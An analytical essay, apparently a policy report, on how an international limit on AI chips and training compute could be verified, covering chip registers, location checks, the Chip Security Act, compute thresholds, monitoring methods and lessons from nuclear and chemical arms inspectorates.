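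Intelligence is also hard to share. A government that learns of a secret data centre from a spy may be unable to publish the evidence without exposing the spy, and the accused country can say the charge is made up. Other countries then have to decide whom to believe, and they often side with their allies. An inspector's report would give them a common set of facts, which would make sanctions easier to organise.

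National counts might also miss some chips or count them more than once. If a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre, each of the three governments could leave the chips for another to count, or all three could count them. Common rules for registers would solve much of this, and a small office could maintain the rules without inspecting anyone. The American and Chinese dialogue has no such office, though adding one would be a modest change.

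### Whether other countries would follow

Other countries would probably follow a limit that the United States and China both wanted. Few of them can make advanced AI chips, so if both powers refused to sell to anyone outside the agreement, most countries could not build a large new cluster. They might resent the arrangement, but they could do little about it apart from smuggling chips or using the ones they already had.

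Other countries are less likely to accept limits that only the United States or only China supports. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A country that disliked American conditions could turn to China instead, though the partnerships don't commit anyone to rejecting limits. China would need Huawei's chips to supply such a country, and these are still fairly scarce. If they became plentiful, controls on American chips would mostly move customers to Chinese ones.

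Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have more leverage than most countries because they make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. The 2023 export controls suggest that the Dutch, at least, would cooperate with a request from Washington. A cap on total production would cost these suppliers far more than losing some Chinese customers, and they might want compensation or a say in setting the cap. If the United States and China gave them regular votes on the cap, the arrangement would start to resemble a central body.

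## Whether chips can be counted and their use checked without general surveillance

Whoever enforces a limit on AI chips has to count the chips and find out what they are computing. Thiel expects this to lead to a record of every keystroke. MIRI thinks the monitoring can be much narrower, because breaking the limit would take far bigger machines than the ones people own. The arithmetic mostly supports MIRI, though more strongly for counting chips than for checking their use.

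### How big a site has to be

MIRI's drafts require reports of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, ban those above 10^24, and do not regulate groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s do about 6.3 × 10^15 useful operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
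|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 days | 80 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimated a week and two years for 16 chips by assuming 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. MIRI's first draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so developers who switch to smaller numbers get no extra operations under the limit and reach it sooner.

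On either set of assumptions, inspectors can ignore ordinary computers. A good gaming card would take more than 300 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and an office laptop would take far longer. The owner of 16 H100s could secretly finish a training run of 10^22 FLOP, even though developers would have to report a run of that size under the drafts. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless.

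A site with 100,000 H100s, by contrast, needs constant monitoring, but few sites in the world are that large. If inspectors came once a month, such a site would have time for about a hundred forbidden runs between visits. Even the 24 hours' notice before a challenge inspection would allow three.

These figures hold only for today's training methods, and better ones would push the 16-chip limit down.

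### Watching the factories

New chips are the easiest to count because so few plants can make them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably ran in only two or three plants. Their draft would track each chip through the production of its memory and main processor, packaging (which joins the two), testing and assembly into a server.

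Inspectors can count at several stages of production and check the counts against each other. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers ship five million stacks and the packaging plants report 800,000 finished H100s, about a million stacks are unaccounted for, and somebody has to explain where they went. Breakage and unsold inventory would account for some.

Some of the plants that make AI chips also make phone and laptop chips, but inspectors can tell the two apart because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Inspectors would learn how many chips each customer ordered and how many came out faulty, figures that chipmakers guard closely, but they would not need to learn anything about the people who use the chips.

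Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

Chips would be harder to count in China. TSMC has reason to cooperate with a count because it has many foreign customers and needs to please the American government. SMIC's plants in China mostly serve Chinese buyers, and a count there would be worth little to Washington unless foreign inspectors could enter the plants.

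### Following each chip, and what American law requires

The drafts would require chips to be tracked by serial number once they leave the factory. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders. The first draft gives the agency a right to watch the move, and the second also requires the agency's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certifies their destruction, because otherwise a government could report a thousand as scrap and then repair them.

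Escorting every shipment would take a lot of people, but chips that could prove their location would save much of that work. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides location checks into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. An asset-reported check relies on what the device sends, which a smuggler may be able to fake. A topology-based check infers the device's location from its place in the network.

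Delay-based checks are harder to fool. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and even light would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a Singapore server in five milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. Someone who copied the secret key could answer from Singapore while the chip worked elsewhere.

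*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this on Nvidia H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

American law did not yet require location checks in early December 2026, but Congress was close to a decision. The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to make companies fit advanced chips with location verification. A House committee passed a revised bill in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), that allows a year and covers only chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. The revised bill also lets the department choose among methods, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia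 Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists as inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location pings. A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a signed reply from the chip.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual US defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had already backed a group of chip measures for the bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political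 Wire, 2026). The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which matters because a company can rent a chip without moving it.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia employees told him in technical discussions that they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

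The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encrypted telephones that the government could still listen to. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it. A location reply is much less dangerous than a key to private calls, because it needn't give anyone access to what the chip is computing. But any new function in a chip's software can contain mistakes, and a mistake in this one would be in millions of chips.

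The committee asks for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. This seems right, and random or short-notice visits would be better.

Even a strong version of the act would provide only part of what a mutual slowdown needs. It covers exported chips, so it would leave out the huge data centres in the United States that China would most want to count. China also has little reason to trust a signal that American companies design and the American government reads. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Both governments would have to examine any shared mechanism before they relied on it.

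MIRI's second design lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely, but CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that nobody may read the act as requiring a "kill switch". If even supporters of chip tracking feel they have to promise this, a treaty that includes remote switch-off will have trouble in the Senate.

### Finding the chips already sold

Some plans for chip controls would track only new production, on the grounds that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems clearly right, because a hidden site with 10,000 old chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in three days no matter how many new chips are monitored elsewhere.

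The research group Epoch AI put the existing stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and companies have bought many more since. Most are easy to find because they sit in a few very big data centres, whose owners often advertise them. Scher and colleagues propose starting with those. Inspectors would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. This would cover most chips quickly, but most clusters are smaller, and reaching the rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take up to two years.

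The methods for finding chips depend on the size of the site. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, so a site that large needs power lines visible in public satellite images. Inspectors could visit every building with an unusual demand for electricity, including aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody had filled one with chips. For clusters of a thousand or so, Scher and colleagues rely more on interviews with the technicians who build data centres and on several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Below a hundred chips, satellites and power meters are useless. Governments would have to offer to buy or store people's chips, watch the repair trade, and run sting operations against illegal dealers.

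*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less optimistic about finding rogue data centres and recommends tracking the chips themselves. The two views are compatible, because satellites are good at finding data centres that companies built openly, but a government that planned to cheat could put its chips in an existing factory or under a mountain. Acquiring 10,000 chips without leaving a sales record would be harder.

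Smuggled chips are the main gap in those records. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, which the United States had barred from China, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues thought the total number of smuggled H100s was probably between 100,000 and a million by 2025.

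So nobody knows the figure to within a factor of ten. The range Scher and colleagues give is equivalent to between less than 1 percent and about 7 percent of the chip stock estimated by Epoch AI. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16, and if they were all in one building, they could finish a forbidden run in seven hours.

China's government could find most of these chips, since its companies are using them. But registering them would give Washington a list of purchases that broke American export rules, probably with enough detail to identify the sellers. An amnesty for past smuggling would make China more likely to register the chips honestly. Neither draft offers one, though the storage and compensation schemes would be a natural place to add it.

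Much of this searching is intrusive police work, but national authorities would do nearly all of it. Scher and colleagues think cross-border sting operations would cause too much trouble over sovereignty. They also suggest foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales records. The international body would need enough access to be sure each government searched honestly, which is much less than the power to search homes and offices.

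### Checking what the chips compute

A complete register still leaves open what the chips are computing. MIRI's drafts list six ways to find out.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are present and switched on | Ready, and common in other industries | Equipment, layout and staff |
| Sealed cameras | Whether anyone moves chips or changes the cables | Ready | Who comes and goes |
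| Power, heat and network meters | How busy the chips are and how much data they exchange | The meters exist, but reading training from them is still research | Roughly how much business the site does |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Possibly the kind of work and its size | Early versions, not secure against a government | Little or a great deal, depending on the design |
| Operators' declarations | What the operator claims to have run | Cloud companies already log some of this | Customers and projects |
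| Re-running samples | Whether the declarations are true | Research and prototypes | Code, data and possibly the model itself |

In the RAND study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found six largely independent approaches to verification, three of which depend on people such as whistleblowers. They thought that states could eventually rely on a combination of these, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, and argues that inspectors who worked beside a company's staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make a secret training run extremely difficult.

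That is probably true of a run that takes over a whole site. A patient cheat would use fewer chips for longer. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP could use 1,000 chips for 29 days. It would add at most 0.7 megawatts to a load of about 70 megawatts, an increase that normal variation could easily hide, and an inspector walking past the racks would see nothing unusual.

Limiting the speed of the links between servers makes it harder to train large models. During training, chips must keep sharing their adjustments to the model. If a model consists of 100 billion numbers at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. The links on a typical server with eight H100s can send that in half a second, while a link of 25 gigabits a second would take 64 seconds. Using a trained model to answer questions needs much less traffic between servers, so inspectors could fit slower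 links without affecting customers much. Inspectors would also learn nothing about the customers from the slower links.

But the division between training and use has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and developers adjust it towards the attempts that worked. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use on a network meter. Scher and colleagues based their point about traffic on the methods of 2025, and inspectors who relied only on slow cables would be taking a risk.

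Re-running samples is a more direct check. The operator keeps a record of every job, including the program, inputs and results, and has to lock it before learning which pieces inspectors will check. Inspectors choose pieces at random, run them again on a computer they trust, and see whether the results match. They have to allow for small rounding differences even when the record is accurate, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order.

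Spreading the work out doesn't help an operator evade this method. Seven hours is 0.08 percent of a year, so the forbidden run takes up 0.08 percent of the site's yearly capacity whether it uses every chip for seven hours or a few chips for months. If the operator hides the run behind false records, each randomly chosen piece of work has a 0.08 percent chance of having a false record. Checking about 3,700 pieces would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If each piece were a minute's work on eight chips, a year of checks would use about 500 of the site's 877 million available chip-hours.

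The operator could instead record the chips as idle. Meters on each rack would expose the false record, because an idle H100 draws far less than 700 watts. The methods are therefore much stronger together than alone.

Re-running a piece of work puts secrets at risk, because the inspectors' computer needs the model, which may be worth billions of dollars. Under MIRI's first draft, the agency would re-run the work at its own facility. That would put copies of the world's most valuable models in one building, which intelligence services would try to get into. A sealed computer at the operator's own site would be safer, if both governments examined it beforehand and it reported only whether the results matched. The second draft no longer specifies the agency's facility, so it does not rule this out.

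Mechanisms on the chip could eventually replace many of the inspectors' visits. A secure chip might report how much work it had done as part of a large group of chips, without revealing the work itself. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a careful, hostile government would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, who cite this estimate, knew of no significant progress a year later. Once the mechanisms were developed, engineers would still have to replace or modify the chips already in use. Until that happens, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires that inspectors be on site or that the chips be switched off.

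A newer paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), looks at whether the two main rivals would accept any of this. It draws on past cooperation to explore what American and Chinese verification could and could not do. Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together, which is encouraging, though it commits neither government.

Military and intelligence data centres remain a problem even with good equipment. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less access to the sensitive ones and rely more on automatic checks there. No government would sign an agreement without that concession. But a secret state project would probably be at one of these sites, and automatic checks are the least mature kind. Slow cables and sealed meters seem the best compromise there because they reveal little about the work.

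The other problem is that an operator could use highly capable AI to find flaws in the monitoring software or invent convincing records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand such AI. This is another reason to prefer physical limits such as slow cables.

### Many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid inspectors by linking many small clusters over the internet. Twenty groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months if the links between them were perfect. Real links would make training slower, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between clusters.

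Under the drafts, machines that work together on a task count as one cluster wherever they are, so the twenty groups would be illegal even though each is within the limit. Members must make reasonable efforts to notice when someone buys or collects enough chips to form a cluster. The drafts also restrict research into distributed training and let the agency lower the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possibility.

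None of this would reliably catch twenty small sites. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each has a 1 percent chance a year of being exposed, perhaps by an informer or a suspicious electrician. Twenty sites would then have about a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed for three months, long enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 2,000 sites and 32,000 chips, and the chance that all the sites stayed secret would be less than 1 percent. The sites wouldn't really be independent, since one informer might expose them all or one careful organiser might protect them all. But larger runs should still be harder to hide, so the system can miss small violations and still stop large ones. That is acceptable only while a run of 10^24 FLOP remains well short of dangerous.

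### Who would feel the intrusion

The monitoring would fall mostly on AI companies and data-centre operators. They would have foreign inspectors on their premises at all times, need permission to move equipment, and keep records of every computing job for others to verify. They would probably lose some secrets. Banks and nuclear plants also accept strict inspection, but their inspectors rarely come from a rival power.

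Even a university with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be over the limit. It could keep the chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Many researchers already use rented computers remotely, so this would be more a nuisance than a serious loss of freedom. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take chips under its power to acquire private property for public use, which requires it to pay the owner.

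The chip checks would change little for most people, because few own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. The checks would most affect industry workers, who might have to answer inspectors' questions, and visitors to a suspected site, whom officials could search on the way out. Scher and colleagues estimate that the drafts' separate restrictions on research would affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

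Users' conversations are the most serious exception. When inspectors re-run a sample of a chatbot's work, the sample includes what users typed. If inspectors took only a few thousand short samples a year and re-ran them on a sealed computer, nobody would need to read them. But if the agreement also had to control inference, inspectors would have to know what people were asking for. AI companies already scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. An international body that relied on those scans, or added its own, would be monitoring individuals on a huge scale, even without access to their computers.

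A smaller proposal from Scher and colleagues, to bundle location tracking with essential security updates, also goes further than it needs to. Owners who refused the tracking would go without the security updates. Scher and colleagues concede that this would mainly work on individuals and would not stop a determined government. If the updates covered gaming cards, millions of people would have trackers in their computers, though a single card would take more than 300 years to exceed the training limit. The drafters could limit the tracking updates to data-centre chips and lose very little.

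## What past arms inspectorates did without governing

Foreign inspectors have worked in nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases for decades, and none of the bodies that sent them has become a government. Supporters of a chip agency rely heavily on this record. MIRI, for example, supports articles of its first draft treaty with precedents, many of them from nuclear and chemical agreements. These precedents show that sovereign states can accept intrusive inspection. But the inspectors did their best work in states that wanted them to succeed, and a chip agency might have to work in some states that don't want it to succeed.

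### Keeping account of uranium and plutonium

The IAEA opened in 1957, and the NPT gave it its main job in 1970. The NPT recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member must sign a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check all of that country's nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million, of which it spends roughly €150 million on safeguards.

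The basic method is accounting. A plant's operator reports how much uranium and plutonium came in, went out and stayed, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the operator's figures. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to notice within a month if that much goes missing in a form ready for weapons. Such a loss is hard to detect in the biggest plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore monitor the process as well as checking the books.

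The early agreements gave inspectors access mainly to places that a state had declared, and Iraq exploited this. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha without finding a problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let the IAEA search anywhere. Inspectors then discovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never had a right to enter. Iraq was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also started a rush project to extract weapon-grade uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish between two inspections, but the war interrupted it.

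Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away. The inspectors had no force of their own, but Iraq eventually gave up the equipment because the countries that had just defeated it might have attacked again. These were probably the most intrusive nuclear inspections ever carried out, and they depended on a Security Council order and Iraq's defeat in the war.

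The IAEA's ordinary powers grew more slowly. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already there and 24 hours otherwise. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and have a laboratory check the cloths for specks of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but Brazil and Egypt have long refused it.

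Even minor updates need each state's consent. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the agency had been checking states with little or no nuclear material too lightly, and it offered them a stricter standard text. Some still had not accepted the text twenty years later, and in 2025 the IAEA reported that it could no longer draw a conclusion about them. This does little harm, because these states have hardly any nuclear material. Such delays would do much more harm to a chip agency that needed every member's written consent to lower a training limit.

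### North Korea says no

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the separation plant. Freshly separated plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into the element americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples suggested separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and therefore probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite pictures also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

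In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of those sites. Special inspections are its strongest tool under an ordinary safeguards agreement. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board could only report this to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection in any country since 1993. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

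The inspectors did well to catch North Korea's false declaration within months, using evidence that the country probably didn't know it had left behind. But they couldn't force a government to give them access, and no inspectorate has ever been able to do that without the backing of an army. Access has worsened elsewhere too. According to a statement by the EU, the IAEA could draw no conclusion in 2025 about material at several of Iran's nuclear sites.

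South Africa shows how much easier the work is when a government wants inspectors to find everything. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the NPT in 1991. It later gave inspectors access to its records and sites, including places it had no duty to show them. They found no sign that any nuclear material was missing.

The IAEA has much less access in the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Nuclear Engineering International notes that in these and the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency checks only selected facilities, under agreements the states offered voluntarily. So the IAEA, the model that supporters of a chip agency use most often, has never inspected either country in the way a chip treaty would require.

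### Destroying chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, comes closer. It checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Convention has the same rules for all its members, unlike the NPT. The OPCW has about 500 staff and an annual budget of €83 million.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes and destroyed them all while inspectors checked. Russia had the largest stockpile and finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the Convention allowed. Other members complained about the delays but imposed no penalty. That was probably wise, because both countries were still destroying their weapons and a quarrel might have stopped them.

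The Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it can hide unrelated secrets. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule is better than the Council majority in MIRI's first design or the American and Chinese vetoes in its second. However, a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

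The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General reminded members that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation under the Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people. No member requested a challenge inspection even then. A government that asks for one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing and retaliation if they find something. Members have preferred to send special missions, including to Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

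OPCW inspectors might also struggle to arrive in time. By May 2025, a quarter of member states had neither promised them the two-year visas that the Convention requires nor waived visas for them, 51 had not named the airports or other entry points they should use, and 107 had given no details about radio frequencies. Delays matter more for chips than for chemicals, because a large data centre can finish a forbidden training run in hours, before an inspector waiting a week for a visa could arrive. A chip treaty could avoid this problem by making visas and flight permits a condition of joining.

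Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But Syria's declaration was false. It listed 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there are more than 100 others. Inspectors have raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026. That month they reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

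Inspectors had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for a decade, but they could not search freely until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government began to cooperate. That government added facilities and munitions to the declaration in June 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The OPCW's members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". The OPCW had removed most of Assad's known chemical arsenal during a civil war, but it could not stop him from keeping some weapons and using them.

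*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's shortfall is about $23 million, the price of some 730 H100s in 2025. Any large AI company could easily pay that, so money need not be a serious obstacle for a chip agency. The difficulty is that a single large member can stop an inspectorate's work by paying late.

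### Rivals who inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty without an international agency. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. They kept the warheads, which the treaty did not cover.

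Each side used its own inspectors. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Inspectors also made further visits to check the original declarations and the destruction of the missiles. American missiles were also based in five allied countries, which signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors in. The United States and China could use the same arrangement for data centres in places such as Malaysia.

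Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one missile factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and they X-rayed missile canisters leaving the factory. At bases, they used neutron detectors to check that a canister held an SS-25 with one warhead and not an SS-20 with three. A joint commission met to settle disputes, but it employed no inspectors and could not outvote either government.

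The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and by then neither side had the right to inspect the other. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. It also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty might have failed even with inspectors still in place, but letting inspections expire under a permanent ban was a mistake, which MIRI's drafts avoid.

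New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and never resumed them. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, Russia announced at the time that it would keep observing the main limits voluntarily, and the United States did the same. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. Even if it did, two hostile governments kept roughly to a limit for several years without inspectors. But they had already counted each other's weapons for a decade, and a few extra warheads would not have decided a war.

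New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States did not respond to a Russian offer to keep its limits informally, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A week later Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to Isachenkov (2026), *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. But an American official said he knew of no such agreement, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but with no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

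Argentina and Brazil went further than the Americans and Soviets by creating a joint inspectorate in 1991. Under military rule, both countries had run secret programmes to enrich uranium, and Brazil's armed forces had drilled a deep shaft in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has a permanent staff of about twenty and costs a few million dollars a year. It borrows around a hundred inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities and sends them to inspect each other's plants. A commission with two members from each country oversees it. The IAEA also inspects both countries, under an agreement that took effect in 1994, and reaches its own conclusions.

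Neither Brazil nor Argentina has built a bomb, but ABACC is only part of the reason. The two presidents had been visiting each other's secret plants since 1987, both countries had returned to civilian rule, and neither had a weapon to give up. ABACC confirmed trust that already existed, whereas the United States and China would need inspectors to help create it. ABACC has not ended all secrecy either. In 2004 Brazil stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing its new centrifuges, which it said were trade secrets, and later agreed to show them only the pipes and connections. AI companies would also argue that their models are trade secrets.

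### Why they stayed limited

| Mark | IAEA | OPCW | INF Treaty and New START | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds states without consent | Partly: two-thirds of members can amend its statute | Partly: two-thirds can change technical rules | No | No |
| Bars exit | No: states can leave the NPT at three months' notice | No: 90 days' notice | No: six months' notice and three | No |
| Commands persons directly | No | No | No | No |
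| Taxes | No: members pay dues | No: members pay dues | No | No: two governments share the cost |
| Holds armed force | No | No | No | No |
| Widens its own remit | No: each state must accept new duties | Partly: a majority added a new task in 2018 | No | No |

If each "partly" counts as half a point, the IAEA scores half a point out of six, the same as the Universal Postal Union. The OPCW scores one, and the other arrangements score zero. The OPCW's second half-point comes from June 2018, when members voted 82 to 24 to have it identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. This gave a treaty body new power despite strong opposition from a great power, Russia, although the new task stayed within the field of chemical weapons.

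MIRI's first design scores three. The inspectorates are therefore good evidence that a body with few powers can stay separate from a world government, but much weaker evidence about a body with as many powers as MIRI's. The only existing body in the same range is the Security Council, and it depends on vetoes that MIRI's design leaves out.

It helped that each inspectorate dealt with a short list of objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a precedent, named the ships that each navy had to scrap. Inspectors who measured missile canisters under the INF Treaty had little reason to ask about anything else, and they went home when the inspections ended. After Iraq, the IAEA wanted access to more buildings, mines and workshops, but all of them belonged to the nuclear industry.

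Members could also refuse new duties and leave. This kept the inspectorates from becoming oppressive, but it also let North Korea leave. MIRI's first design gives up much of this protection, since a majority can tighten the limits and a departing state must first surrender its large clusters. That may be justified if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks. But supporters can't cite the IAEA as evidence that the agency would be harmless, because the IAEA has neither power.

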